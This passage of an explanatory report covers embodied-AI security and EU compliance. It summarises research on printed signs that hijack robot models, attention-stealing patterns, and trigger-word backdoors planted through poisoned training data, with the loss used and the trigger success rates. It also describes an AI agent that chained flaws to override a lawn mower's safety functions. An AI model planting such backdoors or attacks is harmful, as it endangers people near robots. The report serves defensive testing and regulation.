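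Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, studied 17 disturbances to the images, instructions, surroundings and movement commands. Many of these disturbances could occur without an attacker. The average success rate of the π0 model fell from 96% to 63%. Irrelevant objects hardly affected the rate, but dead pixels cut it to 21%.

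The models were most sensitive to errors in the movement commands. Random errors of 2.5% of the maximum command cut π0's success rate to 52%, and errors of 5% made it fail completely. An intruder who can alter commands could therefore ruin a task with changes too small to exceed any limit in the motor drives.

### Why small errors grow

A wrong movement changes the next camera image. Suppose the example robot's hand drifts 2 cm to the left as it reaches for a cup. The next image shows the hand in a position that may not appear in any demonstration, so the model's next movement is less reliable and may take the hand further from the cup.

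A simple calculation shows how quickly this can get worse. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each decision and never recovers from one. Over a task of T decisions, the expected number of bad decisions is about

0.001 × T² / 2.

On average, 1.25 of the 50 decisions in a 10-second task will be bad, and about 20 of the 200 in a 40-second task. If the model recovered after every mistake, an average of only 0.05 and 0.2 decisions would be bad. Guo and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why errors in the movement commands did so much damage. A model trained only on recorded demonstrations never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

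Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The strongest laser stripes reduced π0's success rate from 97% to 94% on one set of short tasks, and from 85% to 40% on the long tasks. Some of the difference may instead arise because a long task gives the attack more opportunities to cause a failure.

### Signs and printed patterns

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false sensor signals from misleading text that a camera reads correctly. A model misled by a sign wrongly treats the words as an instruction from someone entitled to give one, so a better camera would not prevent the mistake.

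Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed written signs to reliably mislead robots. They studied systems in which a model takes an image and outputs a written decision, such as where to land, for other software to carry out. Their program searched for effective wording, then for an effective colour, size and position. It tested each sign on many images because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. The wording mattered most, but appearance could also determine whether a sign worked. One driving system correctly ignored a sign while pedestrians were crossing, then obeyed it after the researchers changed only the colours.

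The signs worked in up to 95.5% of tests on an object-tracking drone and 81.8% of tests on the driving system. For a drone making an emergency landing, the paper reports 72.8%, while UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives 68.1%. The drone tests used simulators and the driving tests used photographs. Printed signs also misdirected a small robotic car in a university building more than 87% of the time.

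The attacker in these tests knew the robot's task and its model's standing instructions, and could try signs on the model beforehand. The tests used GPT-4o and InternVL, which are much weaker than current models. A stronger model may be better at recognising that a sign isn't an instruction, but it may also read more of the signs it passes. The results are also only indirect evidence about the example robot, whose VLA produces movements without writing down a decision first.

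Printed patterns can mislead a VLA without using any words. To choose a movement, many models give each region of the image a relevance score and convert the scores into weights:

weight of a region = exp(its score) / sum of exp(all scores).

The weights always add up to 1, so a region that gains weight takes it from the others. Suppose an image has 100 regions, the cup scores 4 and every other region scores 0. The cup gets 36% of the weight. If an attacker adds a pattern that scores 7, the pattern gets 88% and the cup's share drops to 4%, although the cup is still in full view.

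Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, designed printable patterns that work this way. Under severe attacks on real robots, the average success rate was only 23%. The attacker could inspect the model's internal calculations, which is realistic if the robot's maker uses a published model but much harder if the model is private.

### Behaviour planted in training

Someone who can alter the training data can plant a harmful response that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, studied robots that send each request to a large language model on a server, which replies with a list of steps. The large model stays unchanged, and a small set of extra values adapts it to the robot's job. The attacker tampers with the training of those values, which minimises

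loss = error on normal requests + error on requests that contain a trigger word.

In the training data, the answer marked correct for a request with a trigger word is the attacker's plan. The loss also includes normal requests, so the model still does its ordinary work well.

Researchers from Binghamton University planted two triggers in each of seven models. The trigger words produced the harmful plan at least 97% of the time, while accuracy on normal requests stayed above 99%. In a laboratory demonstration, a request to serve an apple made a real robot arm move a toy knife to cut a toy hand. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the team recently presented the attack and a possible defence at a robotics conference.

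The attacker also has to get the trigger word into a later request. If the robot takes spoken instructions from anyone, a passer-by could say the word.

A tester can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments has about a billion two-fragment combinations, which would take more than six years to test at five a second. But other words can also set off the harmful plan. This happened up to 2.5% of the time when Al Nahian and colleagues planted ten carefully chosen triggers. At that rate, adding 200 random words to requests, one at a time, would have a 99% chance of exposing the problem. An attacker who plants fewer triggers may be harder to catch.

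In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), researchers planted similar behaviour in VLAs by replacing 5 of 500 simulated demonstrations. An inspector who watched 50 of the 500 at random would have a 59% chance of missing all five.

The trigger can be an ordinary object. In a *TMT* (2026) demonstration, a robot told to put a carrot in a pot picked up a knife instead when an aubergine was in view. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes simulated robots triggered by their own recent sequence of actions, which a filter that looks for suspicious words or objects cannot detect.

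Signing the finished model doesn't help if someone has already poisoned its training data. The maker also needs a record of who supplied each demonstration, which is hard to keep for shared collections. Li and colleagues describe one with about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

### Harm without a broken part

Ma and colleagues argue that neither language-model security nor older research on cyber-physical systems (CPS) fully explains failures like these. They give four reasons.

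A correct plan can be physically unsafe, because language leaves out details such as force, friction and timing. The plan "Carry the coffee to the table" may match what the owner wants, but if the cup is 6 cm across and filled to 1 cm below the rim, a steady acceleration above about 3.3 m/s² will spill the coffee.

The same action can also have different results in different conditions, as can the fixed motor limits discussed earlier. If a wet floor halves the example robot's deceleration, its braking distance from top speed doubles to about 1.1 metres.

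Their third reason is that errors grow as they pass through the control loop. Ma and colleagues add that the programs in a robot rarely include a measure of uncertainty in the results they pass to one another. A planner may therefore keep the robot moving at full speed when the camera software's output is little better than a guess, instead of slowing it down so the camera can take more images.

A robot can also cause harm through a series of actions that each seem safe. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Many ordinary actions can come between these steps, and a program that checks each action alone may fail to detect the danger.

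Safety engineers already study harm that occurs without a broken part. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as control problems. Analysts list the harms to prevent and draw the control loops. For each command, they ask whether harm could result if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. They then look for what could cause these unsafe commands or omissions. In the aerosol can example, analysts would identify "open the gripper" as unsafe above a hot surface and derive a design requirement from that.

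ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, addresses a similar problem in cars. It covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, such as when glare hides a pedestrian from a camera. Engineers look for situations that trigger such hazards, improve the design, and test for hazardous situations nobody has thought of yet.

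This is a good reply to much of what Ma and colleagues say. STPA was designed to find commands that are safe in one situation and harmful in another, and it covers the whole system instead of approving each part separately. Their argument is stronger against a security review limited to weak passwords, false sensor readings and unauthenticated messages.

These methods are still difficult to apply to a VLA. A kitchen with 100 objects, 20 places to put them and 5 conditions for each place has 10,000 versions of "put it down", too many for analysts to examine by hand. They can write a general rule about hot surfaces, but neither method proves that a neural network will follow it. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to a separate cybersecurity standard. An attacker's sign falls between the two standards because it exploits a limitation of the design without breaking into anything.

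### What the defences gain and cost

Training on disturbed data makes a model more tolerant of similar disturbances. Lu and colleagues added attacked images to 30% of the training data. This helped OpenVLA greatly against blur but hardly at all against misplaced image rows in some tasks. They tested the retrained models only in simulation and against the same six kinds of camera attack, so the results don't show how well the training works against a new kind.

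Guo and colleagues' method repeatedly finds the disturbance that currently causes the most trouble and trains the model on it. Even after this training, π0 completed only 53% of tasks on average when the researchers disturbed its movement commands. On a real robot arm, with 100 demonstrations of one task, their version succeeded 95% of the time under disturbance, compared with 65% for the original. More ordinary demonstrations improved the original model but did not close the gap.

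Yin and Zhang trained the visual encoder to keep the model's attention on the objects needed for the task. None of these methods would teach a robot that it shouldn't put an aerosol can on a hot hob.

A plan checker looks for that kind of mistake before the robot moves. Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviour into ordinary household plans and tested whether six language models could find it. The weakest, Phi-4, missed almost half of the harmful plans when it read each plan as a whole. It did better when the checker removed irrelevant objects, examined one step at a time and kept track of what had changed. But the same method made the stronger models sometimes flag harmless steps, such as walking towards a bin.

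If the test set contained equal numbers of harmless and harmful plans, Grok-3-mini wrongly rejected about 7% of the harmless ones when it read whole plans and 43% when it checked each step. At those rates, a household robot that makes 50 plans a day would raise about 4 false alarms daily with whole-plan checks or 21 with step-by-step checks. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better, so a robot maker should repeat the comparison before choosing a method.

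RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, divides the job in two. A protected language model receives general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings but never sees the user's message, so a malicious user can't talk it into ignoring the rules. It turns the rules into precise conditions for that place, such as "never open the gripper over the hob while the hob is hot". An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against

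safe = condition 1 and condition 2 and … and condition n.

If the plan breaks a condition, the program replaces it with one that doesn't. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the resulting plan always satisfies the conditions, but it is safe only if the conditions are right. For example, if the map doesn't record that the hob is hot, a plan can satisfy every condition and still be unsafe.

In tests with worst-case attacks, the robot carried out fewer than 2.5% of the unsafe plans. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 28 attempts. The robot should therefore stop accepting requests from someone whose plans it repeatedly rejects.

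Plan checkers are hard to use with the example robot because its VLA doesn't output a plan. The maker could add a separate planner that divides the job into steps and gives them to the VLA one at a time. The checker could then examine the steps, but it couldn't determine whether the VLA would carry them out correctly.

Physical limits work regardless of what caused a bad action. Slowing the example robot from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s cuts its kinetic energy from 67.5 to 7.5 joules, but a 30-metre trip then takes 60 seconds instead of 20. Parameshwaran and colleagues' simulation of a stopping controller, described earlier, provides measurements for comparison from an arm working near a person.

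| Defence | Measured gain | Measured cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images, Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA's success with different objects under medium blur rose from 0% to 67% | The paper reports about 3% lower success without attacks; its results average 1.4 points lower |
| Training on the worst disturbances, Guo and colleagues | π0's average success under disturbance rose from 63% to 77% | 0.5 points lower success without disturbance |
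| Training the model's attention, Yin and Zhang | Success under severe attack rose from 23% to 67% in 2,000 real trials | No extra computing time when the robot runs |
| Whole-plan check with Grok-3-mini, Altaweel and colleagues | Detected 95.5% of harmful plans | 7% of alarms were false |
| Step-by-step check with the same model | Detected 94.6% of harmful plans | 31% of alarms were false |
| RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues | Unsafe plans carried out fell from 92.3% to under 2.5% | No reported loss on safe plans |
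| Stopping controller, Parameshwaran and colleagues | Runs in which the arm came within 3 cm of a person fell from 20 of 30 to none | 2 of 30 stops came before the attack began |

The table can't show which defence is best, because each experiment used different attacks, models and measures of success.

### The aerosol can, check by check

Suppose the example robot is in the kitchen with the aerosol can, and its maker has added every protection described so far.

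| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Account, update and network security | Accepts the instruction, because it comes from the owner |
| ROS 2 permissions and CAN tags | Accept every message as genuine |
| Torque, speed and position limits | Allow the movement, because it is slow and within reach |
| Tests for sensor attacks | Don't apply, because nobody has disturbed a sensor |
| Residual detector | Raises no alarm, because the arm moves as commanded |
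| Safety scanner | Doesn't stop the robot, because nobody is too close |
| Emergency stop | Works only if someone notices the danger in time |
| Control barrier function | Allows the movement if its rule covers only distance |
| Screening of the instruction | Probably finds nothing wrong with "put it down" |
| Plan checker | Could reject the step if it knows that the hob is hot and the can is flammable |
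| Temperature interlock | Keeps the gripper closed |

The interlock comes from the STPA requirement. An infrared thermometer beside the gripper sends its readings to the safety controller, which prevents the gripper from opening over any surface hotter than 50 °C. The interlock would work equally well if an attacker's sign or a planted trigger had caused the mistake. The robot also needs a rule for moving the can away, because holding it above a hot hob is dangerous too.

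An engineer can test the VLA itself with an empty can and a cold hob whose heat-warning light is on. The light should be off in half of the runs, because a model that never puts anything on the hob would pass the other half without recognising the danger. The engineer should also vary the wording, add misleading signs, and start some runs with the hand slightly out of place to see whether the model recovers. A separate test with a warm metal plate can check the interlock.

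The interlock also prevents the robot from putting a pan on a hot hob, which is a problem if the robot is supposed to cook. The maker could let the VLA override the interlock for pans, but a mistake by the model could then release the can. It would be safer to put an electronic tag in each pan's handle and have the safety controller open the gripper over a hot surface only when it detects a tag.

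## Showing that a robot meets security standards and law

The engineer now has an inventory, test results and a list of locked settings. Customers and inspectors did not see the tests, so the maker also needs records they can check. Standards describe agreed ways of doing the work and are usually voluntary, while laws set the conditions for selling the robot. In the EU, if a product follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

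### What the standards took from factories and cars

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, grew out of the factory practice of keeping the production network apart from the office network. An engineer groups parts with similar security needs into zones and controls every conduit, or connection between zones. The example robot could have four zones: the phone app and cloud, the main computer, the arm's CAN bus, and the safety controller. The gateway between the Wi-Fi and the main computer would be a conduit, with written rules for what may pass.

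Each zone gets a target security level. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple tools and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with specialist knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers those who also have large resources and strong motivation, as in the Triton attack. Unlike the similar levels used in safety engineering, security levels don't correspond to failure rates, because nobody can calculate how often a skilled attacker will succeed. The evidence consists of the zone drawing, the target for each zone and tests showing that the zone meets it.

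Carmakers already had a standard for dangerous faults, ISO 26262, which covers a car from first design to scrapping. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks over a similar life cycle. It uses the threat analysis described earlier and ends in a cybersecurity case, the counterpart of a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use.

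Earlier editions of ISO 10218 dealt with faults and human mistakes. The 2025 edition adds security requirements for industrial robots, but only where an attack could affect safety. The standard therefore requires a maker to consider an attacker changing a speed limit, but not one stealing camera footage.

### Which laws apply to which robot

Carmakers need official approval before they sell a vehicle. Under UN Regulation 155, an authority certifies the company's system for managing cyber risks and then approves each type of vehicle. The EU has required this for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. The European Commission is extending the requirement to light vehicles with two, three or four wheels, from 11 December 2027 for new types and from 11 June 2029 for existing types.

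Most robots don't need such approval, but two EU laws cover them. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is meant to prevent injuries, including those an attacker could cause. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected hardware and software, and covers data theft as well as physical harm.

The example robot falls under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation. A robot vacuum usually falls only under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Machinery Regulation excludes most household appliances. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, which may exempt some robot dogs. Its research exemption covers only machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, so a humanoid on general sale wouldn't qualify just because a university bought it.

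The Cyber Resilience Act covers the robot and any of the maker's cloud services and phone apps that the robot needs to perform one of its functions. The missing ownership check behind UniBLEed and the broad permissions on Shark's vacuums were both in services of this kind.

Outside Europe, rules for particular products cover some robots. Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices, which can include surgical robots, to give the regulator a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components. China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 sets security requirements for cars, starting with new types in January 2026. Neither rule would apply to the example robot.

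### One model, four sale dates

Each robot must meet the rules in force on the date it first goes on sale in the EU, so two identical robots from the same production line can face different requirements. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that makers have no transition period in which they can choose between the old machinery law and the new one.

| Example robot first sold on | Machine safety | Security |
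|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Machinery Directive of 2006 | Radio-equipment rules; duty to report attacks |
| 1 February 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including protection against tampering | The same |
| 1 February 2028 | The same | The full Cyber Resilience Act |
| 1 September 2028 | Machinery Regulation with added requirements for high-risk AI | The same |

The radio-equipment rules apply to the robot because it has Wi-Fi. They took effect on 1 August 2025 and also cover connected industrial machinery, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends cybersecurity deadline for wireless devices*. The EU is repealing them because the Cyber Resilience Act addresses the same issues, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Cybersecurity* (2025).

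The last row of the table comes from a July 2026 change to the AI Act. The European Union postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from most of the Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

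Those requirements may not apply to the example robot's VLA. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and only if the law also requires an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires that assessment for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that carry out safety functions. On the example robot, a separate controller with a fixed program carries out the safety functions, so the maker can probably assess the robot without an outside body. Keeping the learned model away from the safety functions is good engineering, but it could also exempt the model that chooses every movement from the rules written for AI.

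### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover products regardless of when the maker first released them, including robots sold years ago, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). A maker who learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers must also report severe security incidents. They file all these reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

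A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger this duty, because the law requires reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw. Laflamme's tests of UniBLEed on his own robots would not have triggered it. A maker needs logs to tell a real attack from a fault, as the Maroochy case showed.

At launch, the platform didn't record when a maker became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The maker therefore needs its own dated records to show that it met the 24-hour limit.

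### Taking the example robot to market

Suppose the maker wants to sell the example robot to a hotel in February 2028. It first works out who has to assess the robot. The Cyber Resilience Act sets stricter procedures for products it lists as "important" or "critical". The Commission's 2022 proposal had put robot controllers, sensors and actuators in one of the stricter classes, but the final lists leave them out. Under Article 7, an important component inside the robot, such as its operating system, doesn't subject the whole robot to the stricter procedures. The maker can therefore do its own assessment under both laws, and nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before the sale.

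The next step is a risk assessment, in which Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to consider the robot's intended and foreseeable use, its surroundings, its expected lifetime and the effect of an attack on people's health and safety. The maker must also take care that components from others, including free software such as ROS 2, don't weaken the robot's security. A VLA that the maker downloaded and adapted probably counts as a component too. If the maker finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains that component and share any fix it has written.

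The tests then supply most of the remaining evidence. The table gives the main clauses that each set of records would answer.

| Evidence from the earlier steps | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation, Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of parts, software and attack paths | Article 13(2) to (5); Annex I, Part II(1) | Part B, principle 1 |
| Replay, second-account and open-port tests | Annex I, Part I(2)(d) and (j) | 1.1.9 |
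| False messages on ROS 2 and CAN | Annex I, Part I(2)(f) | 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(a) |
| Signed updates and a support policy | Article 13(8) and (9); Annex I, Part II(7) and (8) | 1.1.9 |
| Attempts to change the drive limits | Annex I, Part I(2)(f) | 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(d) |
| Stopping tests with a hostile main computer | Annex I, Part I(2)(k) | 1.2.1(a) |
| Log of software changes | Annex I, Part I(2)(l) | 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(f) |
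| Sensor-deception tests | Not named | 1.2.1(a), on a broad reading |
| Tests of the VLA under attack | Not named | Not named |

Clause 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation, on protection against corruption, comes closest to the tests in the earlier sections. Connecting another device to the robot must not create a hazard, which a tester can check by plugging a laptop into the CAN bus. The robot must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of every change to that software, including authorised changes. Clause 1.2.1(f) requires the log of changes and safety-software versions to cover five years from each upload.

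Clause 1.2.1(d) forbids the operator or the robot itself from changing the robot's settings in a way that could create a hazard. Many owners customise their robots' safety measures, so a maker can't meet this clause just by choosing sensible settings at the factory.

Clause 1.1.2(e) requires that users be able to test the safety functions, where applicable, and that the maker supply any special equipment and procedures they need to do so. As the buyer, the hotel could use this clause to ask for a way to check the stopping distance and the watchdog timer after each update.

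The maker puts the risk assessment and test reports in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must keep the file for at least ten years. It must also fix flaws for as long as the robot is expected to be in use, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. If the example robot is expected to be in use for eight years, the maker must support it for eight, and an update issued in the seventh year must stay available for ten years, until the seventeenth.

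An update can also mean that the robot has to be reassessed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change that affects compliance with the security requirements can make the robot count as a new product. The Machinery Regulation's test is narrower and covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that require new protective measures. Retraining the VLA every month might therefore require reassessment under the Cyber Resilience Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

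### Turning test results into an argument

A safety case sets out each claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it, because passed tests alone don't show that the tests covered the right dangers. One claim for the example robot might be that an intruder with root access to its main computer can't make it drive faster than 1.6 m/s.

Tests would support that claim if they showed that the drives rejected unsigned firmware and changes to their limits, and that the safety controller cut the power when the separate wheel sensors measured excessive speed. The claim also depends on the assumptions that the intruder has had no time alone with the robot and that both wheel sensors are accurate. Stating these assumptions lets a reader see that a magnet held against a sensor might defeat the speed check, and ask for that test.

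Each result should list the date, the software versions and the number of trials. The technical file should also include failed tests and what the maker changed afterwards. Neither EU law requires a document called a safety case, but writing one makes the file much easier to check.

### What no rule yet requires by name

For a machine such as the example robot, neither EU law sets a test for sensor spoofing. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the risks. A maker could argue that a laser attack on a LiDAR isn't foreseeable because almost all known attacks took place in experiments, but an inspector could reply that researchers have published such attacks for years. Until a standard or a court settles the point, the maker has to decide how much testing is enough.

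The car rules are more specific. UN Regulation 155 lists threats such as false satellite signals and a magnet that causes false readings from a Hall sensor on a gearbox. Carmakers have to consider these threats, but the regulation doesn't specify how strong the signal or magnet should be in a test. Robot standards could include the same list and add measured limits like those in the earlier test plan.

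There are even fewer rules for testing a VLA. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, and the Commission has to reflect that article in the new machinery requirements. If those requirements apply only to AI that carries out safety functions, a maker could sell the example robot without ever testing how its VLA responds to a misleading sign. The maker would still have a general duty to assess risks, but would choose the tests.

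Neither EU law sets a maximum time for detecting an attack, a limit on how far false readings may shift a robot's estimated position, or a success rate for recovery. A buyer who needs those figures has to put them in the purchase contract.

Compliance is harder to judge without harmonised standards. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not cited any for the Cyber Resilience Act, so no product could benefit from the presumption of conformity. For the Machinery Regulation, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. On that advice, a maker would be unwise to ignore published attacks on the sensors it uses.

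### Should the rules have waited?

Five industry associations asked the Commission in January 2026 to postpone clauses 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(f) until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that manufacturers would otherwise have to do much of the work twice in less than 11 months. It adds that harmonised standards would not arrive until late 2026 and that nobody had explained what inspectors expected to find in the logs.

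The associations put the cost at more than €1 million for each platform, a shared design used for a range of machines. Their figures add up to €1.33 million, including €1.2 million for six full-time staff over two years. They estimate that duplicated requirements cost some manufacturers another €5 million. These are members' own estimates, and the paper describes 70% of the larger sum as generic and unavoidable, so it is unclear how much a delay would save. An earlier *Joint industry position* also called for postponing outside assessments of machine-learning safety functions by at least 24 months.

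The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both requests. It argued that manufacturers had known about the security requirements for years, and that those who had done nothing would probably not use the extra time. It also argued that buyers would struggle to tell a protected machine from an unprotected one sold during the delay. It said outside assessors need not wait for harmonised standards, because they can qualify by showing competence and testing sample machines. It added that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fully cover the machinery requirements.

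The industry's complaint about the missing standards was fair, because without them a small company can't easily predict what an inspector will accept. But much of clause 1.1.9 calls for familiar precautions, so it would have been easier to justify delaying the paperwork than delaying the protection. MiR replaced its default passwords years before the Regulation applied, and the engineers at Maroochy already needed a log in 2000.

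The EU's July 2026 amendment left both clauses and their start date unchanged. According to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, the duties to identify software and record changes begin on 20 January 2027.

### Known flaws and missing fixes

From December 2027, a maker may not sell a robot with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025) puts this requirement first in its list of product properties. The rule matters because makers often leave flaws open, or at least don't show that they have fixed them. Only 127 of the 255 robot records (50%) in the Robotic Hacking Community's database had confirmed fixes, compared with 90% for AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

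Some or all of the other 128 robot flaws may also have been fixed, so the true share of fixed flaws could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, if every confirmed fix works. Some makers correct a fault in the cloud or in a firmware update without publishing details. Developers of AI software often work in public, where anyone can see the corrected code, so part of the gap between robots and AI software may exist because AI software fixes are easier to confirm.

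A confirmed fix doesn't protect a robot whose owner hasn't installed it. A robot with no recorded flaws isn't necessarily secure either, since perhaps nobody has examined it. A buyer should ask which software version fixes each known flaw, who tested the fix, and which version is on the robot being delivered. The Cyber Resilience Act should make this easier, because it will require makers to publish information about flaws once an update is available.

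AI is also making unknown flaws easier to find. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that AI agents break the Act's approach. It describes an attacking agent that took control of a Unitree G1. The agent also combined 38 AI-discovered flaws in a Hookii robotic lawn mower to override its safety functions and the boundary that keeps it in its garden. The weakness exposed more than 267 mowers.

The researchers then added several layers of protection, including a defending AI agent. The G1's defences detected the intrusion in under 8 seconds, and the robot kept working. The mower's defences took under 12 seconds and stopped the mower safely. At top speed, the example robot could travel 12 metres in 8 seconds, so a monitor like this can't replace limits in the drives. The attacks also show how quickly a maker's list of known flaws can go out of date. A maker could run a similar agent against its own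 robot before each release and keep the results in the technical file.
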